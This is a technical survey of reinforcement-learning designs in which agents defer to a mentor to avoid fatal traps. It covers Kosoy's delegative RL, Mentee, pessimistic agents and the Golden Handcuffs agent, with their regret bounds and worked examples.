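Kosoy developed delegative reinforcement learning, an algorithm with a regret bound in which the agent can hand doubtful choices to a mentor. At every step, the agent either acts or lets the mentor act. The mentor's action changes the world just as the same action by the agent would, and the agent then sees both the action and the new state. Researchers had studied agents that ask for help since the 1990s, but Kosoy knew of no earlier regret bound for them. The algorithm is intended for tasks such as controlling a spaceship or performing surgery, where a fatal mistake during training is unacceptable and a simulator leaves too much out.

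### What the mentor has to get right

The world is an MDP with finitely many states, and the agent can see the state and the reward. Let $V^0(s)$ be the limit of the optimal value of state $s$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and $Q^0(s,a)$ the same limit if the agent must first take action $a$. Action $a$ is safe in state $s$ if $Q^0(s,a) = V^0(s)$. A safe action may waste some reward, but it never leads into a trap.

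Kosoy calls a mentor $\epsilon$-sane if, in every state, the mentor

- takes only safe actions, and
- has a probability above $\epsilon$ of taking an action that is optimal for a sufficiently far-sighted agent.

A sane mentor can still perform badly. Every arm of a bandit is safe, so a mentor who picks among ten arms at random is $\epsilon$-sane for any $\epsilon$ below 0.1. An agent that always deferred to this mentor would never earn more than the average of the arms. To do better, the agent has to learn from the mentor which actions are safe, and then work out for itself which of them is best.

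### The algorithm

The agent starts with $N$ equally likely hypotheses. Each one specifies how the world responds to actions and how likely the mentor is to take each action in each state. The designer also sets an interval length $T$ and a threshold $\eta$.

1. At the start of each interval of $T$ steps, the agent draws a hypothesis at random, using its current weights, and adopts the optimal policy for that hypothesis as its plan.
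2. At each step, it checks the planned action. If every surviving hypothesis gives the mentor a positive probability of taking that action in the current state, the agent takes it. Otherwise it defers.
3. It updates the weights on the new state and on the mentor's action, if there was one.
4. It removes every hypothesis whose weight has fallen below $\eta$.

If the agent removes the hypothesis it is following, then for the rest of the interval it takes only actions allowed under every remaining hypothesis, and it defers to the mentor when there is no such action.

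This is ordinary Thompson sampling with an added check on the planned action. The agent still has to plan for only one hypothesis at a time, but it does not take the action if the mentor would never take it under even one surviving hypothesis.

As long as the agent has not ruled out the true hypothesis, any action it takes by itself is one the real mentor might have taken there, and is therefore safe, even if the agent has never seen the mentor take it. For example, if a robot's hypotheses differ only in whether it can climb stairs, it can learn that it can climb every staircase in the building by watching the mentor use one.

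### A run with two hypotheses and a trap

Take the two environments with the actions swapped, in which one of $a$ and $b$ gives 1 at every step and the other is fatal. Add an action $c$ that gives 0 and changes nothing. In either environment, the mentor takes the good action with probability 0.2 and $c$ with probability 0.8. Suppose $a$ is the good action.

At step 1 the agent draws the $b$-safe hypothesis, so it plans to take $b$. The mentor would never take $b$ under the $a$-safe hypothesis, so the agent defers. The mentor takes $c$, which has probability 0.8 under both hypotheses, so the weights stay at one half. The agent keeps deferring, whichever hypothesis it draws, until the mentor takes $a$. That action has probability 0 under the $b$-safe hypothesis, so that hypothesis's weight drops to zero, and from then on the agent takes $a$ without deferring.

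On average this takes five deferrals, four of which earn nothing. Over 10,000 steps, the agent loses about 4 units of reward. The mentor acting alone would lose about 8,000, and an agent without a mentor would have an expected loss of at least 5,000 in one of the two environments.

The evidence is often less decisive. In the running example, $a$ gives a reward of 0.6, and $b$ leads to a reward of either 1 forever or 0 forever. Suppose the mentor takes $b$ with probability 0.2 if it is good and never if it is fatal, and otherwise takes $a$. When the agent draws the hypothesis that $b$ is good, it defers to the mentor, and each time the mentor takes $a$, the odds on that hypothesis fall by a factor of 0.8. With $\eta = 0.1$, the agent removes the hypothesis after ten such deferrals, when its weight has fallen below $\eta$ to 0.097, and then takes $a$ forever.

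If $b$ is good, the mentor has an 11 per cent chance of taking $a$ ten times in a row, after which the agent loses 0.4 per step forever. In other worlds, this kind of error could lead the agent into a trap, because the removed hypothesis might have been the only one keeping it out. Averaged over the prior, the chance of ever removing the true hypothesis is at most $\eta(N-1)$. Kosoy accepts this risk, and lowers $\eta$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1 so that the risk tends to zero.

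### Why the agent stops asking

When the agent defers over a planned action, the hypothesis it drew gives the mentor a probability above $\epsilon$ of taking that action, and at least one other survivor gives a probability of 0. Each has a weight of at least $\eta$, so the mentor's choice provides an expected amount of information of at least order $\eta\epsilon$. The agent's initial uncertainty is only $\ln N$ nats. If it never removes the true hypothesis, the expected number of deferrals is therefore at most

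$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta \, \ln\left(1 + \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{1/\epsilon - 1}\right)}$$

In the running example, with $\epsilon$ just below 0.2, the formula gives about 88 deferrals, although the agent can never make more than ten.

### Regret and deferrals in numbers

Averaged over the hypotheses, the agent's regret, as a share of the maximum discounted reward, is at most a constant times

$$\eta N + \frac{\bar{t}}{T} + \sqrt{q} + \frac{q}{\eta}\left(A + \frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)$$

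where $A$ is the number of actions, $\bar{t}$ is roughly the most reward that a safe mistake can cost, and $q$ stands for $(1-\gamma)\,T \ln N$ divided by $\eta$.

| Term | Loss that it covers |
|---|---|
| $\eta N$ | Removing the true hypothesis |
| $\bar{t}/T$ | Ending an interval in a poor but safe state |
| Square root | Following the plan of a wrong hypothesis |
| Last term | Deferring to a mentor who wastes reward |

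A lower $\eta$ makes the agent safer but leads to more deferrals. With longer intervals, the agent changes plans less often but follows each wrong plan for longer. Kosoy balances the terms by letting $\eta$ shrink as $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ and the interval length $T$ grow as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. All four terms then shrink as $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$. The maximum discounted reward is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the regret in units of reward is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-3/4}$. The number of deferrals is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$.

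For $\gamma = 0.9999$, the maximum reward is 10,000. If we leave out all constants, the regret is about 1,000, or 10 per cent of the maximum, and the agent defers about 10 times. For $\gamma = 0.99999999$, the maximum reward is 100 million, the regret is about a million, or 1 per cent, and the agent defers about 100 times.

The constants are large, however. The bound for any single hypothesis contains the factor

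$$\left( N^6 \, \ln N \left(\tfrac{1}{\epsilon} + A\right)(\bar{t} + 1) \right)^{1/4}$$

which is about 86 for 10 hypotheses, two actions, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\bar{t} = 1$. At $\gamma = 0.9999$ the regret bound would then be 8.6 times the maximum reward, which is no guarantee at all. It would become informative only once $1/(1-\gamma)$ exceeded about 55 million, even if a further constant that Kosoy leaves unspecified were only 1.

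The guarantee on deferrals is also probabilistic. The chance of more than $K$ deferrals is at most of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4} + (1-\gamma)^{-1/4}/K$. The first term does not shrink as $K$ grows, because the proof does not bound how often an agent defers once it has removed the true hypothesis.

### What the guarantee assumes

The list must include a hypothesis that correctly describes both the world and the mentor. A designer who knew nothing about a world with 10 states and two actions would need $10^{20}$ hypotheses just to cover every deterministic rule for moving between states. Since the bound grows roughly as $N^{3/2}$, a list that long would multiply the bound by about $10^{30}$. The method therefore suits a designer who can narrow the possibilities down to a few. An earlier version, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017), shows that countably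 infinite lists are also learnable, but gives no rate.

The designer must also know the discount factor in advance. An agent tuned to $\gamma = 0.9999$ uses a weight threshold of about 0.1, ignoring constants. If its owners later turn out to care about the next 100 million steps, the threshold should have been about 0.01 from the start, and the agent may already have taken risks that it cannot reverse.

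The assumption about the mentor is the hardest to meet. The mentor has to be safe in every state, including states that only a more capable agent would have reached. The agent also checks whether the mentor's probability of taking an action is exactly zero. If a hypothesis allowed for human error by giving the mentor a one-in-a-million chance of taking a fatal action, that chance would count as permission for the agent to take the action deliberately. The definition of sanity excludes mentors who might make such a mistake, as real people might.

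A mentor also cannot be sane if it faces a danger it cannot remove, because every step of delay would then risk a permanent loss. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) supported the work, and its summary, *New paper* (2019), mentions a variant that relaxes this requirement. In that variant, the agent can avert catastrophes that the mentor could not avert alone.

For example, suppose a disaster has a one-in-24-million chance of happening at each step. Only a secret code of 30 binary digits can stop it, and entering a wrong code is fatal. The mentor can recognise the right code but would need about a billion steps to find it by chance, so the disaster would almost certainly come first. An agent with a short list of candidate codes can type one out in 30 steps and let the mentor decide whether to enter it.

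Kosoy also extended the method to corrupt states, in which the reward signal and the mentor's advice are no longer reliable. The regret bound keeps the same rate if the mentor never enters such a state from an uncorrupted one, and if it is possible to do nearly as well as the optimum without entering one. According to MIRI, the method also protects the agent from harmful changes to itself, since these are traps too. Kosoy nevertheless called the requirement on the mentor unrealistic for humans, because the mentor must already be able to avoid every catastrophe.

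In a comment on the 2017 version, Michael Cohen suspected that the result covers only ergodic MDPs, because a proof assumes that the agent can reach every state from the start. This assumption seems harmless because it discards only states that the agent could never enter, so any trap it can reach remains.

Finiteness matters more, because in an environment with infinitely many states a mentor can avoid every large mistake and still fail to show the agent what it needs to know. A counterexample of Kosoy's has two environments with the same three actions, $a$, $b$ and "commit". The agent earns no reward until it commits. If it commits at step $n$, its average reward over the next $n$ steps equals the share of its earlier actions that were $a$ in the first environment, or $b$ in the second, and after that it earns nothing. A single wrong choice between $a$ and $b$ loses only about one unit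 of reward, so a mentor who merely avoids large losses can toss a coin each time. The two environments and their mentors then look identical until the agent commits, when it is too late to use what it learns.

### Asking for outcomes instead of advice

Maillard and colleagues (2019), in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, instead let the learner specify a policy and request a roll-out, a record of what happens when that policy runs. Nobody has to know which actions are safe, but the roll-outs must be run somewhere a bad policy can do no lasting harm, such as in a good simulator.

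In a large class of MDPs with traps, the algorithm's "active regret" after $T$ steps is of order $\sqrt{T}$, and it requests only about $\log T$ steps of outside information in the form of roll-outs. For a million steps, ignoring constants, this is about 1,000 units of regret and 14 steps of roll-outs. In grid worlds, the algorithm did better than UCRL and R-Max, two standard algorithms that explore optimistically.

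Plaut and colleagues note that the regret bound of Maillard and colleagues is not a uniform guarantee, because it contains a parameter that depends on the particular MDP. They also describe both this bound and Kosoy's as growing linearly with the number of states, but the bound in Kosoy's theorem depends on the number of hypotheses instead. For the same $\bar{t}$, $\epsilon$ and number of actions, two hypotheses about a world with 500 states give the same bound as two about a world with five.

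### When only the mentor sees the reward

In Kosoy's earlier scheme, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the agent cannot see the reward and has to infer it from the mentor's choices. The scheme works in general environments, not only in MDPs, but it requires a mentor who is nearly rational. Roughly, the mentor must be at least $e^{\beta L}$ times as likely to take the best action as to take one that loses a fraction $L$ of the total value, where $\beta$ measures the mentor's rationality. The theorem requires $\beta$ to grow faster than $t^{2/3}$, where $t = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is the time scale.

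Suppose one of three actions is a trap, one earns nothing and one earns 1, and the agent does not know which is which. For $t = 10{,}000$, $t^{2/3}$ is about 464. A mentor with $\beta = 464$ has a less than 1 in $10^{200}$ chance of taking the trap. But a wasted step loses only 1/10,000 of the total reward, so the mentor need only be about 5 per cent more likely to take the good action than the useless one. The mentor alone would earn only slightly more than half of the possible reward.

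The agent defers for on the order of $t^{2/3}$ steps and then always takes the action it has seen most often. Over those steps, the good action's expected lead over the useless one is of order $\beta t^{-1/3}$, while chance fluctuations are of order $t^{1/3}$. The lead therefore becomes reliable if $\beta$ grows faster than $t^{2/3}$, as the theorem requires.

The regret is of order $t^{2/3}$, compared with $t^{3/4}$ for a merely sane mentor. At this time scale, that is about 464 units instead of 1,000. But the agent defers more often, about 464 times instead of 10. The stronger assumption also rules out the mentor who tosses a coin between $a$ and $b$ before committing. A nearly rational mentor would choose the better action slightly more often, and the agent could detect the difference before it had to commit.

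## Leaving exploration to a mentor in any computable world

Kosoy's example of a mentor who tosses a coin before committing shows that in a world with infinitely many states, a safe mentor may not reveal enough for an agent to act nearly optimally. The agent can still aim to do as well as the mentor. After proving that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated, Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee with this more modest aim. In an online post about Cohen and Hutter's earlier version of the paper, Cohen summed up the attitude behind the design as "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." A person or another trusted entity should explore instead.

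Cohen and colleagues avoid the word "expert" because the mentor can be far from optimal. If the task is flying, the mentor should be a pilot. The mentor could also be an existing program that people trust to be safe but would like to outperform.

### When Mentee defers

Mentee starts with two priors, both with finite entropy. One covers every computable environment, and the other covers a countable list of policies the mentor might be following, which must include the mentor's actual policy. Mentee updates its weights on environments after every step, but updates its weights on policies only after steps where the mentor acted.

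When Mentee acts for itself, it takes the Bayes-optimal action, as AIXI would. It defers with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. Imagine that the mentor acts for $m$ steps in a row, starting $k$ steps ago. Let $g_{m,k}$ be the information per step that Mentee expected, at the start of that stretch, to gain about the environment and the mentor's policy together. The probability of deferring is

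$$\beta(h_{<t}) = \sum_{m \ge 1} \frac{1}{m(m+1)} \left( \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k<m} \min(1,\, \eta\, g_{m,k}) \right)$$

where the sum leaves out stretches that would have started before the agent's first step.

- The constant $\eta$ sets how strongly Mentee responds to the information it expects. With $\eta = 0.1$, a stretch counts fully if it offers at least 10 bits per step.
- The minimum stops any stretch from counting more than fully.
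- An $m$-step stretch has $m$ possible starting points. The formula averages over them and multiplies the result by $1/(m(m+1))$, which is 1/2 for single steps, 1/6 for two-step stretches and 1/12 for three-step ones. These factors add up to 1, so the probability cannot exceed 1.

When Mentee sets its probability of deferring to the mentor, it counts stretches of steps that began in the past, so that the mentor has a chance to finish them. If watching the mentor for three steps would be informative, that stretch raises the probability of deferring by the same amount on all three steps, even if the first one reveals nothing.

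The rule adapts the one that Cohen and colleagues devised for Inq, but Inq counts the information it could gain from its own most informative plan. In the running example, suppose Mentee gives equal weight to the two possible outcomes of $b$, 1 forever and 0 forever, and also to two policies for the mentor: always taking $a$, and taking $b$ a fifth of the time. One step by the mentor has a 10 per cent chance of showing $b$, which would reveal both the outcome of $b$ and the mentor's policy, yielding 2 bits. The expected information is 0.21 bits, including the little that Mentee would learn from seeing $a$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the single-step term adds about 1 percentage point to the probability of deferring.

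After 20 deferrals in which the mentor takes only $a$, the expected information is 0.017 bits, and the term has shrunk to less than a tenth of a percentage point. Mentee is still as unsure about $b$ as it was at the start, but it defers less because it is almost certain that the mentor will not take $b$. Inq could still gain a full bit by taking $b$ itself, so it would eventually take it.

### Why deferral fades and Mentee catches up

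Cohen and colleagues prove two theorems for agents whose effective horizon stays bounded, as it does under geometric discounting. Writing $\pi^M$ for Mentee's policy and $\pi^h$ for the mentor's, the theorems state that, with probability 1,

$$\beta(h_{<t}) \to 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \liminf_{t \to \infty} \left( V^{\pi^M}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi^h}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \right) \ge 0$$

So Mentee's probability of deferring goes to zero, and its value comes to match or exceed the mentor's. An agent that always deferred would match the mentor trivially, but it could never do better and would take up all of the mentor's time.

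The first proof follows the one for Inq. If deferral did not fade, Mentee would expect to learn more from the mentor than the combined entropy of its two priors allows. Let $\rho_m(t)$ be the term in the formula for an $m$-step stretch that starts at step $t$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_t \rho_m(t)^{m+1} \right] \le \frac{\eta \, \mathrm{Ent}(w)}{m^2(m+1)\, w_0}$$

where $w_0$ is the prior weight of the true environment and the true mentor policy together. Each term therefore goes to zero. Their sum does too, because the longest stretches contribute so little: those of 100 steps or more never add more than 1 percentage point in total.

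This bound gives little information about how soon deferral fades. The single-step term is at most 0.5. With $\eta = 0.1$, an entropy of 10 bits and $w_0 = 0.001$, it can exceed 0.1 on no more than 50,000 steps on average. For ten-step stretches, the same bound would allow the term to stay above half its maximum for about $5 \times 10^{36}$ steps.

The second theorem follows in four steps.

1. Since the deferral terms vanish, Mentee has almost nothing left to learn from watching the mentor for any fixed number of steps. Its squared error in predicting what would happen under the mentor is at most the expected information divided by the weight it gives the truth. That weight stays above some positive level, so the error vanishes.
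2. Mentee also comes to predict the results of its own policy correctly, as every Bayesian agent does.
3. With a bounded horizon, accurate predictions over a fixed number of steps are enough for accurate estimates of value.
4. Mentee chooses the policy it values most, so it never rates the mentor's policy above its own. If the mentor's policy were really worth 0.7 and Mentee's 0.6, one of the two estimates would have to be wrong by at least 0.05, which can happen only finitely often.

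The argument also shows how Mentee can surpass its mentor. Mentee learns to predict the results of any short plan whose actions the mentor takes with at least some fixed probability, even if the mentor rarely carries out the whole plan. If the mentor picks at random among ten safe arms of a bandit, Mentee can learn how much reward each arm gives and then choose only the best one.

Cohen and colleagues knew of no stronger guarantee for general computable environments that didn't doom the agent. When a reader of the online post asked what useful guarantee could be weaker than asymptotic optimality, Cohen suggested only this second theorem.

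### A test in a small grid

No computer can run Mentee exactly. In *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Catt (2022) leaves open how far from computable Mentee is, and notes that it may be even further than AIXI, depending on the list of mentor policies. In the experiment, all the agents used an approximate planner that looked six steps ahead.

The world was a 10 × 10 grid with walls, traps and reward dispensers. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell held a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee's list of possible mentors included every policy that picks at random from some set of directions in each cell, which makes $15^{100}$ policies.

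Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor. The three asymptotically optimal agents fell into traps, which is unsurprising because an agent that enters ten new cells blindly has only an 11 per cent chance of avoiding every trap. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about one in 15 steps (a fraction of 0.067, with a reported margin of 0.025). Cohen and colleagues observe that its deferral probability declined slowly and that their planner made Mentee slow to return to a dispenser after the mentor had led it away.

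The experiment shows that an agent can learn from a safe but aimless mentor how to earn reward. The small grid makes this easy, because a random walk soon covers much of it. The mentor never made a mistake, and its exact policy was on Mentee's list.

The rewards also made Mentee cautious when it acted for itself. Under its prior, every unvisited cell had a one-in-four chance of being a trap. Entering an unvisited cell would risk −30 per step for a gain of at most 1 per step, an expected loss of at least 6.75 per step. A Bayes-optimal agent would therefore keep to cells it knew, with or without a mentor. As a result, the experiment hardly tested the main danger that the theorems leave open, that Mentee would enter a trap on its own initiative.

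### Safe exploration and unsafe exploitation

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that exploration is the only part of Mentee's behaviour that is safe. When Mentee chooses a step itself, poor generalisation from what it has seen could lead it to destruction.

In the running example, this can happen even though the mentor knows to avoid $b$. Suppose $b$ is fatal and the mentor always takes $a$, but Mentee's prior puts weight 0.7 on $b$ having a good outcome. Mentee watches the mentor take $a$ a thousand times. It treats the mentor's policy and the environment as independent, so it learns nothing from these choices about whether $b$ is dangerous. The weight stays at 0.7, and Mentee takes $b$ the first time it acts for itself. Kosoy's agent can avoid this mistake because each of its hypotheses describes the world and the mentor together.

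Both theorems still hold after Mentee falls into the trap. The second compares Mentee's reward with what the mentor would earn starting from the history Mentee has produced, and in the trap the mentor would also earn 0. Mentee earns 0.6 less per step than a mentor who had kept control from the start.

The guarantee therefore permits destruction, as asymptotic optimality does, but does not require it. With a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.7, Mentee would take $a$ forever, match the mentor and survive, whereas a strongly asymptotically optimal agent would eventually take $b$. Later designs, including Ebtekar and Cohen's, also restrict what the agent does when it acts for itself.

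### What the mentor has to provide

The mentee's exploration is only as safe as the mentor. In a forum discussion of a related design, Cohen stressed that the mentor must act safely but need not know what is safe. Cohen granted that if the mentor killed everyone, the combined system would too, but did not count this against the proposal.

An alternative to Mentee is to have a person block dangerous actions as they come up. Cohen and colleagues think blocking is better than Mentee if the person can recognise the danger, because it interferes less with an otherwise successful agent. But a person may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions when an agent begins it, even one they would never carry out themselves, if they would never do so only because it is complicated and unfamiliar.

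Even a very careful mentor adds some risk. If each deferral carried a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal slip, an agent that deferred on 6.7 per cent of its first million steps would have a 6.5 per cent chance of dying from such a slip in that time. The first theorem shows that the rate of deferral falls to zero, but not that the total number of deferrals is finite, so it does not limit this risk over an unlimited life.

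The mentor must also cope with situations that Mentee has created. A pilot who has flown safely for decades may still be unable to recover from a spin that only a student would have entered. Mentee hands over control according to how much it expects to learn from watching the mentor, not how much danger it is in. It may defer in a safe situation where the mentor's habits are still unclear, and keep control in a dangerous one if it expects to learn nothing from watching.

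### The comparison with raising children

Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising a child. For years, parents try to keep the child's surroundings nearly ergodic in the respects that matter, so that the child may break an arm but not its neck. During that time, the child is supposed to form beliefs accurate enough to recognise, for the rest of its life, which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. Cohen and colleagues suggest that artificial agents may need a theory of "parenting" too.

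Mentee captures only part of how parents keep a child safe. Parents limit the damage while their child explores, whereas Mentee leaves the exploring to its mentor and watches. A parent can also pull a child away from the road without being asked, but the mentor can act only when Mentee defers. Parents also want their child to stay safe in situations the parents never demonstrated, and neither theorem protects Mentee there.

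## Pessimistic agents that hand over control in unprecedented situations

Mentee leaves exploration to its mentor, but it still takes the fatal action $b$ if its prior gives enough weight to a good outcome. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents an agent that is also cautious when it acts for itself, because it judges every policy by the worst result among the environments it considers plausible.

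### Acting on the worst plausible environment

At each step the agent ranks environments by their current weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a threshold $\beta$. These environments form the plausible set $\mathcal{M}^\beta_t$. The agent then follows the policy whose lowest value within the set is highest:

$$\pi^\beta_t = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta_t} V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$$

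In the running example, suppose the environment where $b$ turns out well has weight 0.7 and $\beta$ is 0.95. Neither environment's weight exceeds 0.95 by itself, so the plausible set contains both. The worst value of $b$ is 0 and the worst value of $a$ is 0.6, so the agent takes $a$. If the environment where $b$ turns out well had weight 0.96, the set would contain only that environment and the agent would take $b$.

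Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent relies on a mentor to explore. To decide whether to defer, the agent randomly draws one environment and one model of the mentor's policy, according to its current weights, and calculates the value of that policy in that environment. It defers if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. It also defers whenever the highest worst-case value it can achieve is 0. If the true rewards always stay above some positive minimum, the agent defers less and less and its performance catches up with the mentor's. The result for Mentee is similar, and neither result gives a rate of convergence.

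### What it means to respect precedent

The new result concerns events that have never happened. An event $E$ here is a set of histories that each end with an action, and $E$ happens when the agent's history enters the set. Let $\mu_E$ be an environment identical to the true one until $E$ happens, after which every reward is 0. Let $c_E$ be the prior weight of $\mu_E$ divided by that of $\mu$. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability at least

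$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w_\mu}$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time. Either the mentor causes it first or it never happens. They sum this up as "pessimists respect precedent".

The proof uses the same kind of untested threat as the dogmatic prior. Until $E$ happens, $\mu_E$ and $\mu$ make identical predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays at $c_E$. As long as $\mu_E$ is in the plausible set, any policy that causes $E$ now has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then either finds a policy with a positive worst-case value, which cannot begin by causing $E$, or defers. The argument fails only if $\mu_E$ drops out of the plausible set, which is unlikely for $\beta$ close to 1 because the probability that the weight of the true environment ever falls to $1/c$ of its starting value is at most $1/c$.

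Suppose $w_\mu = 0.01$ and $c_E = 0.001$. To keep the probability of failure below 1 per cent, $\beta$ must be at least 0.9999999. If the mentor acts alone at first and the resulting data raise the weight of the true environment to 0.5, a $\beta$ of 0.999995 is enough.

The designers have to trust the mentor not to cause $E$, and some program must be able to check for $E$ within the time and memory limits that define the agent's class of environments. The designers do not have to describe $E$ or even be able to recognise it.

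The theorem covers only who takes the last step into an unprecedented situation. In another example, a mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it comes to choose heads more than half the time. An outside observer will therefore eventually become 99 per cent sure that the coin is not fair, which would probably never happen if the mentor chose every action. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably let the mentor take the action that finally convinces the observer, but the agent's earlier choices will have brought the observer close to that point.

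### The Golden Handcuffs agent

In April 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen published a simpler design called Golden Handcuffs. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior includes environments that can give a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is large. After a long run of rewards between 0 and 1, the agent expects them to continue. A new scheme can then improve its reward by at most 1 per step, but might reduce it by more than $L$. The agent still maximises its expected reward under a single prior, so it does not need to search for the worst plausible environment.

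Suppose that in the running example the agent gives a small probability $p$ to an environment where $b$ leads to $-1{,}000$ forever, and divides the rest 70 to 30 between the good outcome and the ordinary trap. It values $b$ at $0.7(1-p) - 1{,}000p$. If $p$ is more than about 1 in 10,000, this is below 0.6 and the agent takes $a$. The ordinary trap's reward of 0 would not have deterred it, so the agent avoids that trap only because it cannot rule out something far worse.

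At each step when no mentor is already in control, the agent follows three rules:

1. If no policy has a predicted value above $-1$, a mentor chooses the next action.
2. With probability $t^{-1/3}$, a randomly chosen mentor takes over for $\ln t / (6(1-\gamma))$ steps.
3. Otherwise the agent takes the Bayes-optimal action.

The first rule is for safety and the second for exploration. The second applies ever less often, but the decline is slow. For $\gamma = 0.99$, and ignoring safety handovers, the schedule gives:

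| Step | Chance that a mentor takes over | Steps in control | Share of time under a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 115 | 93% |
| 1 million | 1% | 230 | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 | 26% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 461 | 4% |

### What the agent earns and how often it hands over

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's regret against its best mentor is of order $T^{2/3+\epsilon}$ after $T$ steps, for any $\epsilon > 0$. At every step, they compare the agent's value with the value the best mentor would have from the same history. The bound applies to the sum of the squared shortfalls and to the number of steps on which the shortfall exceeds a fixed size. Ignoring constants and $\epsilon$, a noticeable shortfall occurs on at most about 10,000 of the first million steps. An agent in a trap would have no shortfall, so protection against traps has to come from the separate safety theorem.

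The expected number of safety handovers in the agent's whole life is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma} \ln \frac{1}{w_\mu}$$

The agent predicts a value of $-1$ or less only if its mixture gives negative rewards a discount-weighted average probability of at least $1/L$ over future steps. The agent never receives a negative reward, so every safety handover involves a wrong prediction. As with any Bayesian mixture, the prior weight $w_\mu$ limits the total error, and this limits the number of handovers. For $L = 1{,}000$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $w_\mu = 0.001$, the bound is about 690,000 handovers.

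### Measuring how new a moment is

In a general environment no history repeats, so every moment is new in some sense. The safety theorem therefore needs a measure that distinguishes a robot's first encounter with a fire from its ten-thousandth uneventful morning. It uses stopping complexity, which Vovk and Pavlovic (2016) introduced in *Universal probability-free prediction* as part of a theory of the complexity of time.

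*Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* (Andreev, Posobin and Shen, 2017) explains the idea with directions for a driver on a long road. Telling the driver to take exit number $N$ requires about $\log_2 N$ bits. "The first exit after the first bridge" is a short message, however far away the bridge is. "The last exit before the bridge" is not allowed, because the driver has to turn off before seeing the bridge.

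The stopping complexity of a history is the length of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning and halts at its end, without reading further. The first time a robot's temperature exceeds 80 degrees has a low stopping complexity, even if it happens after a billion steps. An unremarkable moment that late may have no shorter description than its step number, which takes about 30 bits. Andreev and colleagues show that fewer than $2^n$ moments in any one history can have a complexity below $n$, so fewer than 1,024 moments have a complexity below 10 bits, however long the agent runs.

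### Why the agent is never the first to cause a simple event

Let $K(E)$ be the length of the shortest program that can tell, for any history, whether $E$ has just happened. The safety theorem implies that if

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

the agent never causes $E$ by its own choice until a mentor has caused it. The constant $C$ depends on the universal machine behind the prior, but not on $E$, $L$ or the history. The proof has five steps.

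1. Take any environment in the prior and add a program that watches the history and halts when $E$ first happens. Up to that moment the combined environment copies the original, and afterwards it gives $-L$ forever.
2. The addition takes about $K(E)$ bits plus a constant number $c$. Every environment therefore has a doomed copy with at least about $\delta = 2^{-K(E)-c}$ times its weight.
3. Until $E$ happens, each copy predicts the same as its original, so no experience can change the ratio of their weights. If an action would cause $E$ for the first time, the agent must therefore give a probability of at least about $\delta$ to receiving $-L$ forever after taking it.
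4. All other outcomes are worth at most 1, so the value of the action is at most
$$(1-\delta)\cdot 1 - \delta L = 1 - \delta(L+1)$$
which is $-1$ or less once $L + 1 \ge 2/\delta$.
5. The agent acts for itself only if its best action has a value above $-1$, and it then takes that action. An action that would cause $E$ can never qualify.

The designer of a dogmatic prior has to choose which events to punish. A universal prior doesn't require this choice, because for every event that a program can detect, it already includes a hypothesis that the event will be punished. The size of $L$ determines which of these hypotheses affect the agent.

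The agent also hands control to a mentor if the world, rather than the agent's own action, causes a simple event that has never happened before. The mentor can then take precautions, such as shutting the agent down.

This guarantee is stronger than the one for the 2020 agent because it has no probability of failure and the required $L$ does not depend on how complex the true environment is.

### How large the penalty must be

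For an event with $K(E) = 20$, the theorem requires

$$L \ge 2^{20} \cdot 2^{C} = 1{,}048{,}576 \cdot 2^{C}$$

Ebtekar and Cohen give no value for $C$. If $C$ were 10, $L$ would have to be about 1.1 billion, and if it were 100, about $10^{36}$. Twenty bits is also only enough for two and a half characters of ordinary computer text. An event that takes 1,000 bits to describe would require an $L$ of more than 300 digits.

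A large $L$ weakens the other guarantees. With the same $\gamma$ and $w_\mu$ as before, the bound on safety handovers for $K(E) = 20$ is about 720 million steps, even if $C = 0$. The bound on the squared shortfalls grows roughly with $L^2$. For a single mentor and these numbers, it is too loose to be useful for the first $10^{40}$ steps. The agent may do far better than these bounds, but no experiment has tested whether a useful compromise between safety and performance exists.

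A larger $L$ also protects against early repetitions of an event. The agent can cause the $n$th occurrence only if

$$n \log_2^2(n+1) > L \cdot 2^{-K(E)-C}$$

If $L$ is exactly at the required minimum, one mistake by a mentor ends the guarantee. If $L$ is 1,000 times the minimum, the agent cannot cause the event until it has already happened 36 times.

### What the agent may fail to do, and what it may build

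The agent is not computable. The 2020 paper shows how to restrict such a design to events that a program can check quickly, but Ebtekar and Cohen expect the restricted version to still be very slow.

The design also treats good and bad novelties alike. Suppose no mentor can keep the reward above 0.9 for 100 steps in a row. A short program can recognise such a streak, so an agent with a large enough $L$ would break off the streak rather than complete it. More capable or adventurous mentors would widen what the agent may do, but someone would have to establish that these mentors are safe. As with Mentee, the mentors must also cope with situations they did not create.

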